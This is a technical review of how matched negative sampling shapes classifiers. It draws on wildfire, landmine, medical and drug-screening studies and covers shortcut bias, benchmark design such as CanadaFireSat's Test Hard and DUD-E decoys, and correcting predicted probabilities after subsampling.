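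In an invented example, half of a plant's workers started early, when doses were high, and half started late. The plant exposed 90% of the early starters and 10% of the late starters to a high dose, which triples the risk of a rare leukaemia. Starting date affects the risk only through dose. Then 75% of the workers with leukaemia had a high dose, compared with 50% of all workers. The odds of a high dose are 3 to 1 among the cases and 1 to 1 among random controls, which gives an odds ratio of 3.

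Early starters make up 70% of the cases, so a researcher who matches on starting date also draws 70% of the controls from early starters. 66% of the controls then have a high dose, and the odds ratio falls to about 1.5, even though radiation is just as dangerous.

The researcher can recover the true odds ratio of 3 by comparing cases only with controls from the same starting period. But most of these pairs don't help estimate the effect of dose, because both workers had the same dose. A case and a matched control have different doses only 18% of the time, compared with half the time for a case and a random control.

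*The curse of dimensionality*, which covers risk factors for childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, defines overmatching as matching on a variable that is not itself a strong risk factor but is so closely tied to the exposure that nearly everyone in a matched set has the same exposure. In *A simulation study on matched case-control designs*, matching on a cause of the exposure biased the estimated effect unless the analysis adjusted for the matched variable, and adjusting made the estimate less precise. *Causal Diagrams* adds that matching in a case-control study cannot remove confounding by itself and can introduce a selection bias, which adjustment then removes.

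For a classifier, adjusting for the matched feature means including it as an input. In the example, this restores the full effect of dose but also creates a false signal. The matched controls include more early starters than the workforce does, so an early start looks protective. Two highly exposed workers have equal risk regardless of when they started, but a classifier trained on the matched data would score the late starter higher by ln(7/3), or 0.85 in log-odds. A classifier trained with random controls would score them equally.

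A fire dataset could have the same problem. If fires depended only on temperature and a researcher matched on month, the classifier would learn that a hot day in April is more dangerous than an equally hot day in July. Leaving the month out of the inputs would avoid this false signal, but the classifier would then underestimate the effect of temperature.

### Fire weather in Canada

*CanadaFireSat* matches samples on the Fire Weather Index, which combines weather and vegetation moisture. Both affect whether a fire can burn, so the matching is on a cause of the event. Models predict which 100-metre patches of a 2.64 km square will burn in the next eight days. The developers trained them on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested them on 2023, when fires burned about 14 million hectares, seven times the average for 1972 to 2015.

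To choose the training negatives, the developers sorted the available squares in each region and year by the index, divided them into ten bins, and drew the same number from each. Because the bins hold equal numbers of squares, this reproduces the natural distribution of the index, as a large random sample would. About 40% of the negatives come from the four lowest bins, where the index is mostly close to zero.

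The index separates the classes well. Positives make up 13% of the samples with an index below 5 but 77% of those with an index between 20 and 30. Above 20, the models did about as well as a rule that predicts fire everywhere. The 77% is this high because the sampling kept a large share of the fires and a tiny share of the non-fires. Even in 2023, only about 1.5% of Canada's land burned in the whole year.

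The developers suspected that this made the models look better than they were, so they built a harder test set, Test Hard, with the same fires but different negatives. They grouped the fires by region, month and land cover, and divided the index values in each group into ten bins. They drew negatives evenly across those bins, about two for every fire. The negatives in Test Hard therefore resemble the fires in month, land cover and fire weather.

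The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision, as a percentage. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-S is a transformer.

| Model | Inputs | Ordinary test | Test Hard | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Satellite images and environmental data | 57.0 | 27.1 | 52% |
| ResNet-50 | Satellite images | 53.3 | 26.3 | 51% |
| ResNet-50 | Environmental data | 49.9 | 24.5 | 51% |
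| ViT-S | Satellite images and environmental data | 56.3 | 25.1 | 55% |
| ViT-S | Satellite images | 51.2 | 25.7 | 50% |
| ViT-S | Environmental data | 49.2 | 21.2 | 57% |
| Fire Weather Index alone | – | 43.1 | 21.1 | 51% |

Three other network designs fell by 51% to 54%. The random level (the share of patches that burned) was 19.6% in the ordinary test set and probably about 17% in Test Hard, judging by the sample counts, so the difference explains little of the fall. The index alone scored more than twice the random level in the ordinary test set but only slightly above it in Test Hard.

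The developers' explanation is that ignition is hard to predict. When the weather is equally dangerous in both classes, they differ mainly in whether a fire was started, by lightning or by a person, and the inputs contain little information about either cause. Adding population density, road density and daily lightning raised the best model's score on Test Hard only from 27.1 to 27.8.

This is weak evidence that ignition is unpredictable. The road data had a resolution of 8 km and the lightning data half a degree, or about 55 km from north to south. The models also trained on ordinary negatives, which fire weather already did much to distinguish from the positives, so learning about ignition would have improved their predictions less. The developers propose training on negatives like those in Test Hard but did not try it. In the western United States, Pourmohamad and colleagues saw a large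 gain on matched absences after adding similar absences to the training data, so the proposal would be worth trying here.

The models that used only satellite images did not receive the index, yet their scores fell about as far. They could still infer the season and the vegetation from the images, and they also received the day of the year. Test Hard matches on month and land cover as well as the index, so its results cannot show which of the three mattered most.

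Even a perfect model of fire weather would do badly on Test Hard, because the matching removes the differences such a model detects. The fall is therefore not evidence that the index is a shortcut. The index also still predicted fires in 2023, a year the models had not trained on.

Test Hard instead measures how well a model can tell which of several equally dry places will burn, which is a narrower skill. The best model beats the index by 6 points on Test Hard and by 14 points on the ordinary test. Test Hard is more relevant to an agency choosing between equally dry forests than to one deciding which week to put crews on standby, because the second agency needs a model that uses fire weather.

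The dataset may also contain a real sampling shortcut that matching on the index would not remove. The negatives exclude squares that burned in an earlier year since 2015, but the published rules have no such exclusion for positives. In the training set and both test sets, a burn scar from those years could therefore appear only in a positive. A network that receives satellite images could learn to treat old scars as a sign of fire, although recently burned forest usually has less left to burn. The developers report no test for this.

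### What matched negatives cannot teach

The proof by Zhang and colleagues shows how completely matching can remove information. In their interaction networks, the rate at which sender u contacts recipient v at time t is a product:

λ_uv(t) = λ_u(t) × π_uv(t)

Here λ_u(t) is how often the sender contacts anyone, and π_uv(t) is the chance that the sender then chooses v. Because each negative shares its sender and time with a real interaction, the ideal classifier's score is:

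score = log π_uv(t) − log q(v)

where q(v) is the chance that the sampler picks v as the replacement recipient. The factor λ_u(t) has dropped out.

Suppose account A makes ten payments a day and sends 30% of them to B, while account C makes one payment every ten days and sends 60% of its payments to D. A pays B three times a day, and C pays D about once every 17 days. If the sampler picks all recipients equally often, the ideal classifier still scores the payment from C to D higher, because 60% is more than 30%. Both scores would stay the same if either account became more or less active, so nobody could work out an account's activity from the scores, even with unlimited training data.

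The result applies only to the ideal score. Zhang and colleagues note that a trained model may still represent activity internally, but that training does not encourage the model to use it. Losing information about activity is harmless when the task is to choose between recipients for one sender at one moment, because the sender's activity would add the same amount to every candidate's score. It matters when a user compares different senders or times.

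Information about activity has to come from outside the matched comparison. Zhang and colleagues estimated each sender's current rate from the timing of past interactions, using a model with fewer than 20 parameters, and added its logarithm to the scores of existing models. They tested the combined models using pairs with past contact as negatives. The average precision of one model, TPNet, rose from 62.9% to 88.2% on data about trade between countries and from 69.2% to 83.9% on flights, but did not change on data from the Canadian parliament. These negatives probably favour the activity term, since some of their senders may have become inactive after the earlier contact. The gains on the trade and flight data still show that the matched training had left out useful information.

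The proof also applies to time. If every fire's negatives come from the same date as the fire, an ideal classifier can rank places within a day but cannot distinguish dangerous days from quiet ones. This could be acceptable if the model is used to decide where to send crews, but not if it is used to decide when to call them up.

### Testing reliance on age in chest X-rays

Medical researchers have a similar problem with age, which affects the risk of many diseases but can also mislead a model. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a model relies on age. It counts that reliance as a shortcut only if that reliance makes the model's errors depend on the patient's age without considerably improving its accuracy.

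Their main example is a network that looks for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The test has five steps:

1. Add a second output to the network that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features.
2. Vary the training signal from this output. A positive signal makes the features hold more information about age, and a negative one makes them hold less. The researchers used 25 settings with five training runs each, which gave 125 models.
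3. Freeze each model's features and train a simple predictor of age on them. A smaller error means that the features hold more information about age. The range ran from about 6.4 years, for a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years for always guessing the average.
4. Measure how much each model's rates of correct detections and false alarms change with age.
5. Check whether the models that hold more information about age also have errors that depend more on age.

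Brown and colleagues ran this test on the original data and on two subsamples. For the biased subsample, they mostly dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. For the balanced one, they made the ages in the two classes approximately the same, which is matched subsampling with age as the proxy. A negative correlation in the table means that the more information a model held about age, the more its errors depended on age.

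| Data | Age gap between classes | Correlation | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.882 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | 0.901 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.883 |

The biased data produced a strong shortcut and the highest AUC. Balancing removed the sign of a shortcut with no apparent drop in AUC, which supports matching. But the classes originally differed in age by only three years, so balancing age could remove little information. The three AUCs also appear to come from differently sampled test cases, which makes them hard to compare exactly. Matching on a strong cause such as fire weather should lower AUC much more.

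A model's features can also contain information about age without its predictions relying on it. Brown and colleagues compared models whose features predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on biased data. So even if a fire model's features reveal the month or the distance to a road, its predictions may not depend on that information.

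A large gap between the classes does not prove that a model relies on the feature either. In the data for a skin-condition model, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model missed acne much more often in older patients. The correlation was only −0.18, with a p-value of 0.07, and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main reason for the missed cases. However, they accept a correlation of −0.22 as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so they reach different conclusions from similar correlations. The acne correlation is still far weaker than the one for the biased X-rays, even though the age gap is larger.

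Fire researchers could adapt the test by varying how much a network's features reveal about the Fire Weather Index. If features that revealed more about the index led to more missed fires in mild weather and more false alarms in dry weather, with no real gain in overall accuracy, the network would be relying on the index too heavily. The test needs only data from the same source as the training data. This is also its main limitation because, as Brown and colleagues point out, even a link with a known biological cause may not hold where the model is used.

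### What would settle a given case

Knowing what causes an event can sometimes show whether a feature is a shortcut before anyone trains a model. The test is whether changing the feature alone would change the chance of the event. Drying out a forest makes it more likely to burn, so dryness is real information. Moving a landslide report from one archive to another has no effect on the slope, so it is safe to match fully on the archive, provided the archive is not also tied to an informative feature.

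Knowing that a feature affects the outcome is not enough to rule out a shortcut if the strength of the effect varies between places. According to *CanadaFireSat*, the Fire Weather Index works less well on peatlands, and researchers had to recalibrate it for Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The benchmark's best network also scored 11.9 points lower on wetlands than in needleleaf forest on F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of fires detected. This may be partly because the network relies on fire weather data that suits forests, although wetland fires can also burn underground, where satellites miss them. A model trained mostly on forests could therefore use the index as a shortcut on peatland, even though dryness contributes to fires in both.

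Data from a place where the link differs can provide a more direct test. If the proxy predicts the event equally well there, it probably carries real information. If its effect disappears or reverses, much of what the model learned was specific to the original data. For a recording bias, a complete survey of the same place can provide the test instead, because it removes the bias and leaves the real effect.

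The Norwegian storm of 2023 allows such a comparison, because its landslides were recorded in both a systematic survey and the national database. Judging by the survey, a landslide within 50 metres of a road was about 4.6 times as likely to enter the database as one elsewhere. Someone training a model on the database could correct for this by sampling negatives 4.6 times as densely near roads as elsewhere. Any remaining effect of roads that the model learned could then be real, for example because road cuts weaken slopes. Full matching would have hidden that effect.

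## Do models trained on matched negatives work in deployment?

Matching discards nearly all the ordinary negatives, such as wet fields and remote hillsides, which make up most cases in deployment. The model may then have to extrapolate to large parts of the map, and its probabilities will be calibrated to the training sample instead of the deployment distribution.

### Landmines in Afghanistan

Before deminers visit a region, analysts use maps and reports to decide which areas might contain mines. Cirillo, Solmaz and colleagues trained classifiers to help with this step (*Desk-AId*, 2024). Their positives were two points from each of the 12,098 hazardous areas that Afghan mine-clearance organisations had recorded before 2020. Their basic models used seven features: elevation, slope, population density, and the distances to the nearest building, road, waterway and national border.

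Nobody had a record of land confirmed as safe, so the researchers first drew as many random negatives as there were positives from anywhere in the country outside the recorded areas. A random forest trained on three quarters of these data reached an F1 of about 0.9 on the remaining quarter. This F1 is averaged over the two classes, so random guessing on balanced data scores about 0.5.

They then tested the same model on negatives 50, 500 and 5,000 metres from a known hazard. Its F1 fell to between 0.49 and 0.57, close to guessing. The model could tell mined districts from unmined ones but could not find the edge of a minefield, which deminers need to know to search less land. Part of the fall was unavoidable, because two points 50 metres apart have almost the same elevation, population density and distance to a road.

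Next, the researchers trained models on near negatives. They reasoned that experts are more likely to have surveyed land near a known hazard, so fewer of these negatives should be unlabelled positives. Landslide researchers who sample outside a buffer assume the opposite about land near an event. The models trained on near negatives did better than the first model on near test points but poorly on random ones. All their negatives came from regions with recorded hazards, so they had learned nothing about the vast areas without records.

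Finally, Cirillo and colleagues mixed near negatives from all three distances with random negatives from the whole country. They call this set the best trade-off across all the tests.

In a harder test, the researchers evaluated the models on two study areas whose points they had removed from the training data. One was a remote area of 360 square kilometres, where 9% of the test points were mined, and the other was near Kabul, where 6% were. Training on near negatives or the mixed set gave the best results in both. But in the remote area, the highest reported AUC, from a random forest trained on negatives 500 metres from a hazard, was 0.640, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

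The best scores on near negatives may depend on a shortcut. They came from a graph neural network, which received the features of each point's five nearest sample points and the distances to them. The researchers placed each near negative at a fixed distance from the edge of a hazard, while every positive shared its hazardous area with a second positive. A network could learn this arrangement, which does not exist in the field.

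### Daily fire maps for Greece and its neighbours

According to *Operational evaluation of data-driven forest fire forecasting models*, no-fire samples that closely resemble fires systematically inflate predicted fire activity. The paper gives this as the reason for its sampling rules but reports no experiment comparing different negatives.

The worked example shows how such inflation could happen. The classifier trained on random negatives raises false alarms for 20% of ordinary non-events, all of them near roads. The classifier trained on matched negatives raises false alarms for 30%, because it predicts an event wherever the vegetation is dry, even far from roads.

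The paper's sampling rules are a compromise between easy negatives and close matches. The researchers selected 23,742 fires and, for each year, twice as many no-fire samples. They took the no-fire samples only from burnable land on fire-free days in the fire season. No location could supply two no-fire samples in the same year, or both a fire and a no-fire sample. The fires come only from the types of land cover that burn most often, so that the model does not learn to predict fires on other types.

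The researchers trained four networks on data from 2009 to 2018 and drew daily maps for July to September of 2020 and 2021. The maps cover a region of about 1,250 by 980 km at a resolution of 1 km, but leave out water, cities and other areas that cannot burn. The researchers therefore never used a model on the kinds of place and season excluded from its training data, a simple way to avoid the problem in the landmine study.

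The table compares results on the selected test samples with results on the maps. Recall is the share of fires detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. Daily recall is the share of one day's burning pixels that the network gave a probability above 0.5, and the last column gives its median over 103 days with fires. A CNN is a convolutional network, and the ConvLSTM also uses data from the previous nine days.

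| Network | Recall, test samples | Precision, test samples | Median daily recall, maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic CNN | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Deeper CNN 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Deeper CNN 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| ConvLSTM | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The ConvLSTM was the worst network on the test samples and the best on the maps, where it detected more than 99% of the burning pixels on 40% of the days. A selected test set can therefore rank models wrongly, but this result is not evidence about negatives, because recall depends only on the fires. The maps include every burning pixel on burnable land and give each day equal weight, while the test set contains only a selection of fires.

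Precision does depend on the proportion of negatives. With two no-fire samples per fire, the ConvLSTM's precision of 0.73 implies that it raised a false alarm for about 16% of the no-fire samples. If it performed equally well on a map where one pixel in a thousand was burning, only about 0.5% of its alarms would be correct.

On maps for days without fires, where any high probability is a false alarm, the ConvLSTM gave most of the region probabilities near zero, while the other networks gave more pixels intermediate or high values. Averaging the predictions of seven ConvLSTMs reduced the false alarms further but did not improve daily recall, because a fire that only one or two of them detected disappeared in the average. The paper does not give a false-alarm rate for any of these results.

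Fire-free days are also the easiest days for these networks, because all their no-fire training samples came from such days. A network could learn to recognise dangerous weather and then predict fire across much of the region, which would increase daily recall without adding any false alarms on fire-free days. The ConvLSTM probably did not predict fire that broadly, since its maps for four days with fires were more sharply localised than maps of the Fire Weather Index. But the evaluation doesn't measure how well the networks separate burning from non-burning places on the same day.

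Look-alike negatives are more likely to inflate predictions when they replace ordinary negatives than when researchers add them to a representative sample. This may explain why Pourmohamad and colleagues' results for the western United States seem to contradict the claim about inflation. Adding look-alikes reduced the area that their model rated as high-risk, but most of their sampled absences were still ordinary ones.

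Training sets that mix matched and ordinary negatives therefore have the best support so far. The evidence comes from work on landmines and wildfires, and from species models that Zbinden and colleagues trained on target-group and random points together. Training only on ordinary negatives has the opposite weakness, and the scores of *CanadaFireSat*'s models fell by half on Test Hard. The right proportions probably depend on the use, and none of these projects produced a general rule for choosing them.

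Test results should also cover both kinds of negative. In *Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) report separate scores for their whole region and for places with more past fires, because the many places where nothing burns can hide differences between models.

### Matched patients and future patients

Medical records allow a more direct test, because researchers can train a model on matched patients and then apply it to everyone who visits later. Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2026) did this for digestive cancers that appear at an unusually young age, in *Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes*. Two of their training sets were cohorts, which include patients whether or not they later develop the disease. The cohorts had 256,854 and 415,529 patients, and 0.12% to 0.17% of them developed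 cancer within two years. Five other training sets had ten matched controls for each patient with cancer, so about 9% of the patients were positives.

The researchers tested all the models on a later cohort that represented the intended use. The table gives the best area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score below 0.002 if the later cohort had a similar rate of cancer.

| Algorithm | Best score | Training data behind it |
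|---|---|---|
| LASSO (logistic regression that drops weak inputs) | 0.068 | Cohort |
| XGBoost | 0.086 | Matched controls |
| Neural network | 0.070 | Matched controls |

Models trained on matched controls can therefore rank ordinary patients well. But the matched sets that did best were also built by counting back from the date of diagnosis, so their advantage may come from the timing of the data rather than the matching. Matched designs usually scored better in internal tests, but that advantage did not always last in the later cohort.

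*Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* (Xie, Puttock and colleagues, 2026) shows why the later cohort matters. The case-control models had an average AUC of 0.85 and the cohort models about 0.70, with the same inputs and kind of network. Each model was tested on the kind of data it had trained on, so the gap does not show which would work better in a clinic. Among the fifth of patients with the highest scores, 64% in the case-control data and 14% in the cohort later had an asthma attack. Much of that difference is because attacks followed 22% of the visits in the case-control data but affected only 6.5% of the cohort.

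Fan and colleagues found that the raw predicted probabilities greatly overestimated the risk in the later cohort. The rankings were less clearly a problem.

### Correcting the odds

Researchers who know how they sampled the negatives can calculate how far the probabilities are off. Suppose they keep every positive and a fraction β(s) of the negatives in bin s of the proxy. Within that bin, the positives stay the same and the negatives shrink by the factor β(s), so the odds the model learns are too high by 1/β(s). To recover the true odds, the researchers multiply:

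true odds = β(s) × learned odds

*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) derives this for any sampling rule in which a negative's chance of selection depends on its features. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) gives the equivalent rule for log-odds, which is to subtract the shift the sampling added.

In the worked example, suppose that the 1,000 positives are all the recorded events in an area and that the pool contains 10,000 non-events, 2,000 of them near a road. To match the positives, the researcher keeps 800 of the 2,000 non-events near a road (β = 0.4) and 200 of the other 8,000 (β = 0.025). The table shows the predicted risk before and after correction, where s is nearness to a road and z is dry vegetation.

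| s | z | Events | Non-events in pool | Matched model | Corrected by 0.1 everywhere | Corrected by bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 560 | 600 | 70% | 19% | 48% |
| present | absent | 240 | 1,400 | 30% | 4% | 15% |
| absent | present | 140 | 2,400 | 70% | 19% | 6% |
| absent | absent | 60 | 5,600 | 30% | 4% | 1% |

The correction by bin is exact. In the first row, for example, 560 of 1,160 cases (48%) were events. But the correction also brings back the effect of roads. It multiplies the odds near roads by 0.4 and the odds elsewhere by 0.025, a ratio of 16. The natural logarithm of 16 is 2.77, which is the difference between the +1.39 and −1.39 that nearness to a road contributed before matching. Every place near a road again ranks above every place far from one, and the AUC on the whole pool returns to 0.86. After discarding 9,000 negatives, the researcher has the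 same classifier that random negatives would have produced.

A model with the proxy removed cannot recover the true risk for each value of the proxy, because that risk includes the proxy's effect. The matched data alone cannot supply that effect, but *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies* cites a proposal to take it from the full cohort.

*Methods for individualized assessment of absolute risk in case-control studies* (Ten Haaf and Steyerberg, 2016) discusses a lung cancer model with a similar correction, which Karp and colleagues built from a case-control study in Montreal. They used population data for the city to weight the controls by age and sex, which allowed them to calculate absolute risks. The correction makes sense for lung cancer because age is a real risk factor and a doctor would want the prediction to include it.

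If the proxy is only a shortcut, a single correction is more suitable. The researcher in the worked example kept 1,000 of 10,000 negatives, so the factor is 0.1 everywhere. The predicted risk is then 19% for each of the 3,700 dry places, which adds up to 700 events, and 4% for each of the other 7,300, which adds up to 300. Both totals are exactly right because dryness and nearness to a road are independent within each class in this example. With related features, a single factor would be less accurate. The model underpredicts recorded events near roads and overpredicts them elsewhere, as intended if the difference exists only in the records.

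The researcher could also make a partial correction. If a survey found that people were four times as likely to record an event near a road, the researcher could correct by bin and then divide the odds near roads by four. For rare events, about a fourfold effect of roads would remain, and this effect may be real.

The same factors can be used as weights to estimate performance in use from a matched test set. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* argues for weighting in studies that use sampled controls. In the worked example, each matched negative near a road represents 2.5 non-events in the pool, and each of the others represents 40. The matched classifier raises false alarms for 240 of the negatives near a road and 60 of the others. After weighting, these represent 3,000 of the 10,000 non-events, or 30%. The estimate is noisy because only 200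 negatives represent the 8,000 non-events that are not near a road.

No correction works where β is zero, as it was across most of the country for the landmine models trained only on near negatives, which had no training examples there. Where the training data do cover the area, the correction can change how a map should be read. In the landmine study's remote area, an XGBoost model trained on the mixed set gave 71% of the points a probability above 0.4, which the researchers mapped as high or very high risk. Positives made up half of the model's training data but only 9% of the points in that area. If its negatives had been a fair sample of the safe land there, a probability of 0.4 would correspond to a real risk of about 6%, below the area's average of 9%.

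### Look-alike negatives as a way to save data

Statisticians also recommend negatives that resemble the positives, for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. Wang and colleagues prove that when events are rare, how precisely a model can be fitted depends on the number of positives. Discarding most of the negatives loses almost no precision as long as the remaining ones still greatly outnumber the positives. Cutting them to about the number of positives loses information, and the choice of which negatives to keep then matters. The best rule favours negatives that a preliminary model assigns a high probability of being events.

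Fithian and Hastie use a similar method for logistic regression. They fit a preliminary model, keep each case with a probability equal to that model's error on it, and correct the final model for the sampling. If the model has the right form, its estimates have only twice the variance they would have with the full data, even when the sample is a tiny fraction of the data. Keeping up to five times as many cases reduces the extra variance from 100% to 20%.

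These methods select negatives that resemble the positives but always apply the full correction, so the final model still uses every feature that predicts the event. Matching to remove a shortcut deliberately omits part of that correction. The result on the number of negatives still applies to both approaches, and suggests keeping several matched negatives per positive when the pool is large enough.

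### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the model can represent the true odds. Fithian and Hastie invented an example in which it can't. Half of a population eats oatmeal, and 10% have a family history of a rare disease. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. A logistic regression that gives oatmeal a single effect has to estimate one somewhere between the effects in the two groups.

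A model trained on the full population estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. The same model trained on equal numbers of cases and controls estimates a factor of 0.44, so oatmeal appears protective. In the full population, almost nobody without a family history has a noticeable risk, so the model mainly fits people with one. Subsampling raises everyone's odds of disease in the training data, which gives the larger group without a family history more influence. Correcting the overall odds afterwards does not restore the original estimate for oatmeal.

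Decision trees have a different problem. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) predicted human-caused wildfires in the Lac La Biche region of Alberta. Each case was one day in a 10 by 10 km square, and only 0.06% of the training cases had a fire. They kept between 1% and 10% of the negatives at random, trained random forests of 500 trees, and corrected the probabilities with the formula above, using a single β. They then summed the probabilities to predict the total number of fires from 2012 to 2016.

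A good correction should give nearly the same total whatever the value of β and however many features each tree considers at every split. But the total depended on both, and the largest was more than 40% above the smallest.

Phelps and colleagues use simulated data to explain the effect of this setting. When trees consider more features, they become more alike, and the forest's probabilities move slightly closer to 0 or 1. The correction greatly enlarges small differences near 1. With β at 0.03, the highest probabilities from two forests were 0.952 and 0.984 before correction, and 0.373 and 0.649 after it. Individual trees in the simulations also overestimated the rare class, by up to 23%, although the effect of β was not consistent across all the wildfire models.

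The researchers also tried keeping only 0.1% of the negatives, which left fewer than two for each fire. This setting is the closest to the one-to-one samples common in matched subsampling, and some of the models trained this way predicted more than twice as many fires as occurred. Matching could make the errors harder to detect, because β differs between bins, so the probabilities in each bin would be wrong by a different amount.

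Phelps and colleagues therefore advise against using the formula with forests trained on subsampled data. They suggest methods that learn the correction by comparing a model's predictions with what happened, such as beta calibration, which fits a smooth curve from predicted to observed risk. They did not test these methods on the wildfire data, but Fan and colleagues tested a related one on cancer risks. This method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls. It brought the predicted risks much closer to the observed rates and largely preserved the ranking of patients, although some error remained.

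A learned correction needs a separate sample with the natural mix of negatives, including the ordinary ones that matching discards. If the correction curve depends only on the model's score, it still leaves out the proxy, so two equally dry places get the same probability whatever their distance from a road. In the worked example, such a curve would give 19% and 4%, the same values that the single factor of 0.1 gives.

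## Is matching on one feature enough?

Matching requires the researcher to identify and measure the unwanted difference, but positives and negatives usually differ in several irrelevant ways. Samples matched on distance to a road may still differ between the two classes in population, in the age of the satellite images or in the agency that filed the report.

### What a match on one feature leaves behind

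Matching on a proxy s also balances a second feature t only if t depends on the class through s alone. Otherwise, the term log [p(t | s) / q(t | s)] stays in the log density ratio, and the classifier can use it.

Suppose people report fires by mobile phone, so that recorded fires are more common where there is phone coverage, even among places equally far from a road:

| Location | Recorded fires with coverage | Non-fires with coverage |
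|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km of a road | 90% | 70% |
| Farther away | 70% | 30% |

In the worked example, 80% of the positives and 20% of the random negatives are near a road. Coverage is therefore present for 86% of the positives and 38% of the random negatives. Matching on the road raises the share of negatives with coverage to 62%, which leaves a gap of 24 percentage points, half the original.

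The remaining difference in coverage can decide predictions. Near a road, a lack of coverage subtracts 1.10 from the log-odds (ln(0.1/0.3)), while dry vegetation adds 0.85. The matched classifier therefore predicts no fire at any roadside place without coverage, even if the vegetation is dry. Before matching, nearness to the road would have added 1.39, and the classifier would have predicted fire at the dry places. A balance check on the road alone would not detect this problem, so researchers should also check features they did not match on.

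### Why matching on many features runs out of negatives

Negatives can be matched on every suspect feature together, but with five bins per feature, each added feature multiplies the number of cells (combinations of bins) by five. The table is based on a hypothetical pool of 200,000 candidates (about the number of unburned examples in the Victorian wildfire data), spread evenly over the cells.

| Features matched | Cells | Candidates per cell | Cells with at least one candidate |
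|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 125 | 1,600 | 100% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 64 | 100% |
| 7 | 78,125 | 2.6 | 92% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.02 | 2% |

With ten features, only about 20 of 1,000 positives would have a match. Real features are correlated, so candidate negatives fall into fewer combinations of feature values, and typical positives are more likely to have a match than this. Positives with unusual combinations still go unmatched, and if the researcher drops them, the model learns nothing about such cases.

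Matching each feature separately needs far fewer negatives than matching them jointly, but it can leave combinations of features unbalanced. Suppose half the positives are summer cases with coverage and half are winter cases without it, while half the negatives are summer cases without coverage and half are winter cases with it. Each feature is then balanced, but a model can predict every label from the two together.

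Statisticians often match on a propensity score instead. They train a model to predict the class from the suspect features alone, then choose negatives with the same predicted probabilities as the positives. If the model is accurate, this balances all those features together. But if the features separate the classes well, few negatives have scores as high as those of the positives, so matches are again scarce. A longer list of features also makes it more likely that one of them carries real information about the event.

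### Matched decoys in drug screening

Drug researchers have long matched negatives to positives on several features. To test software that predicts which molecules bind to a protein, they mix known binders, called actives, with decoys, which they assume do not bind. DUD-E, a widely used collection, has 22,886 actives for 102 proteins and over a million decoys matched to the actives on physical properties.

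They also wanted to avoid decoys that bind but aren't known to, since these would be unlabelled positives. For each active, they therefore ranked the candidates by structural similarity to it and discarded the most similar 75%. The remaining decoys were similar to the active in the matched properties but different in structure.

Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, showed how much a neural network could gain from that difference. They trained one network per protein on three-dimensional models of each molecule in the protein's binding pocket. The networks' average AUC was 0.98, and it stayed the same when a single dummy atom replaced the protein. Even a method that copies the labels of the most similar training molecules scored above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 proteins.

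This result alone is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the protein is the same for every molecule in one protein's data. Its structure therefore cannot separate actives from decoys unless the network uses how each molecule fits. A better test is whether the networks work on other proteins. Chen and colleagues tested every network trained only on molecules on all 102 proteins, first with the original decoys and then with actives of other proteins as decoys. The second set removes any differences introduced by the original selection rule. The table gives the average AUC.

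| Protein in the test | Original decoys | Other proteins' actives as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| Similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| Different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

A network trained on the molecules of one protein should score no better than chance (0.500) on an unrelated protein, but it scored 0.618 with DUD-E's original decoys. The excess disappeared with the new decoys, so it came from how DUD-E's makers had chosen the original ones. Eleven networks trained on unrelated proteins scored above 0.90 on the enzyme COMT.

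The 0.927 has a different cause. Actives for the same protein often share a chemical skeleton, so a network can recognise new actives by their similarity to known ones. This helps find more molecules of a known type, but it does little to predict how a new type would bind.

Chen and colleagues also trained a network on ten proteins together and tested it on the other 92. Its AUC was 0.80 whether or not the training data included protein structures, but close to chance with the replacement decoys. Because the protein varied between samples here, this is stronger evidence that the network had not learned about binding.

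The match on physical properties was also incomplete. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis in which every DUD-E molecule heavier than 500 daltons was an active, so weight alone identified some of the positives.

In *TopU-LBVS*, a benchmark that tries to close both gaps, Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2026) chose decoys that resemble the actives in six physical properties and in structure. They searched for sets of decoys in which these features carried as little information as possible about the label, instead of filling cells. They then trained a random forest on each candidate set and rejected the set if the forest's AUC was 0.60 or more.

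Ten models were tested on random and matched decoys for seven proteins, with the same training data and actives in both tests. Performance was measured by enrichment, the share of actives among the top-ranked 1% of molecules divided by their share in the whole set, so guessing scores 1. Average enrichment fell from 21.2 with random decoys to 5.5 with matched ones. For one protein it barely fell (13.1 to 12.8), so the effect of random decoys varies greatly between tasks.

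Some structural signal remained after matching. Across all 93 proteins in the benchmark, the best model was a random forest that used only a list of the fragments in each molecule. That signal need not be a shortcut, because a molecule's structure determines whether it binds.

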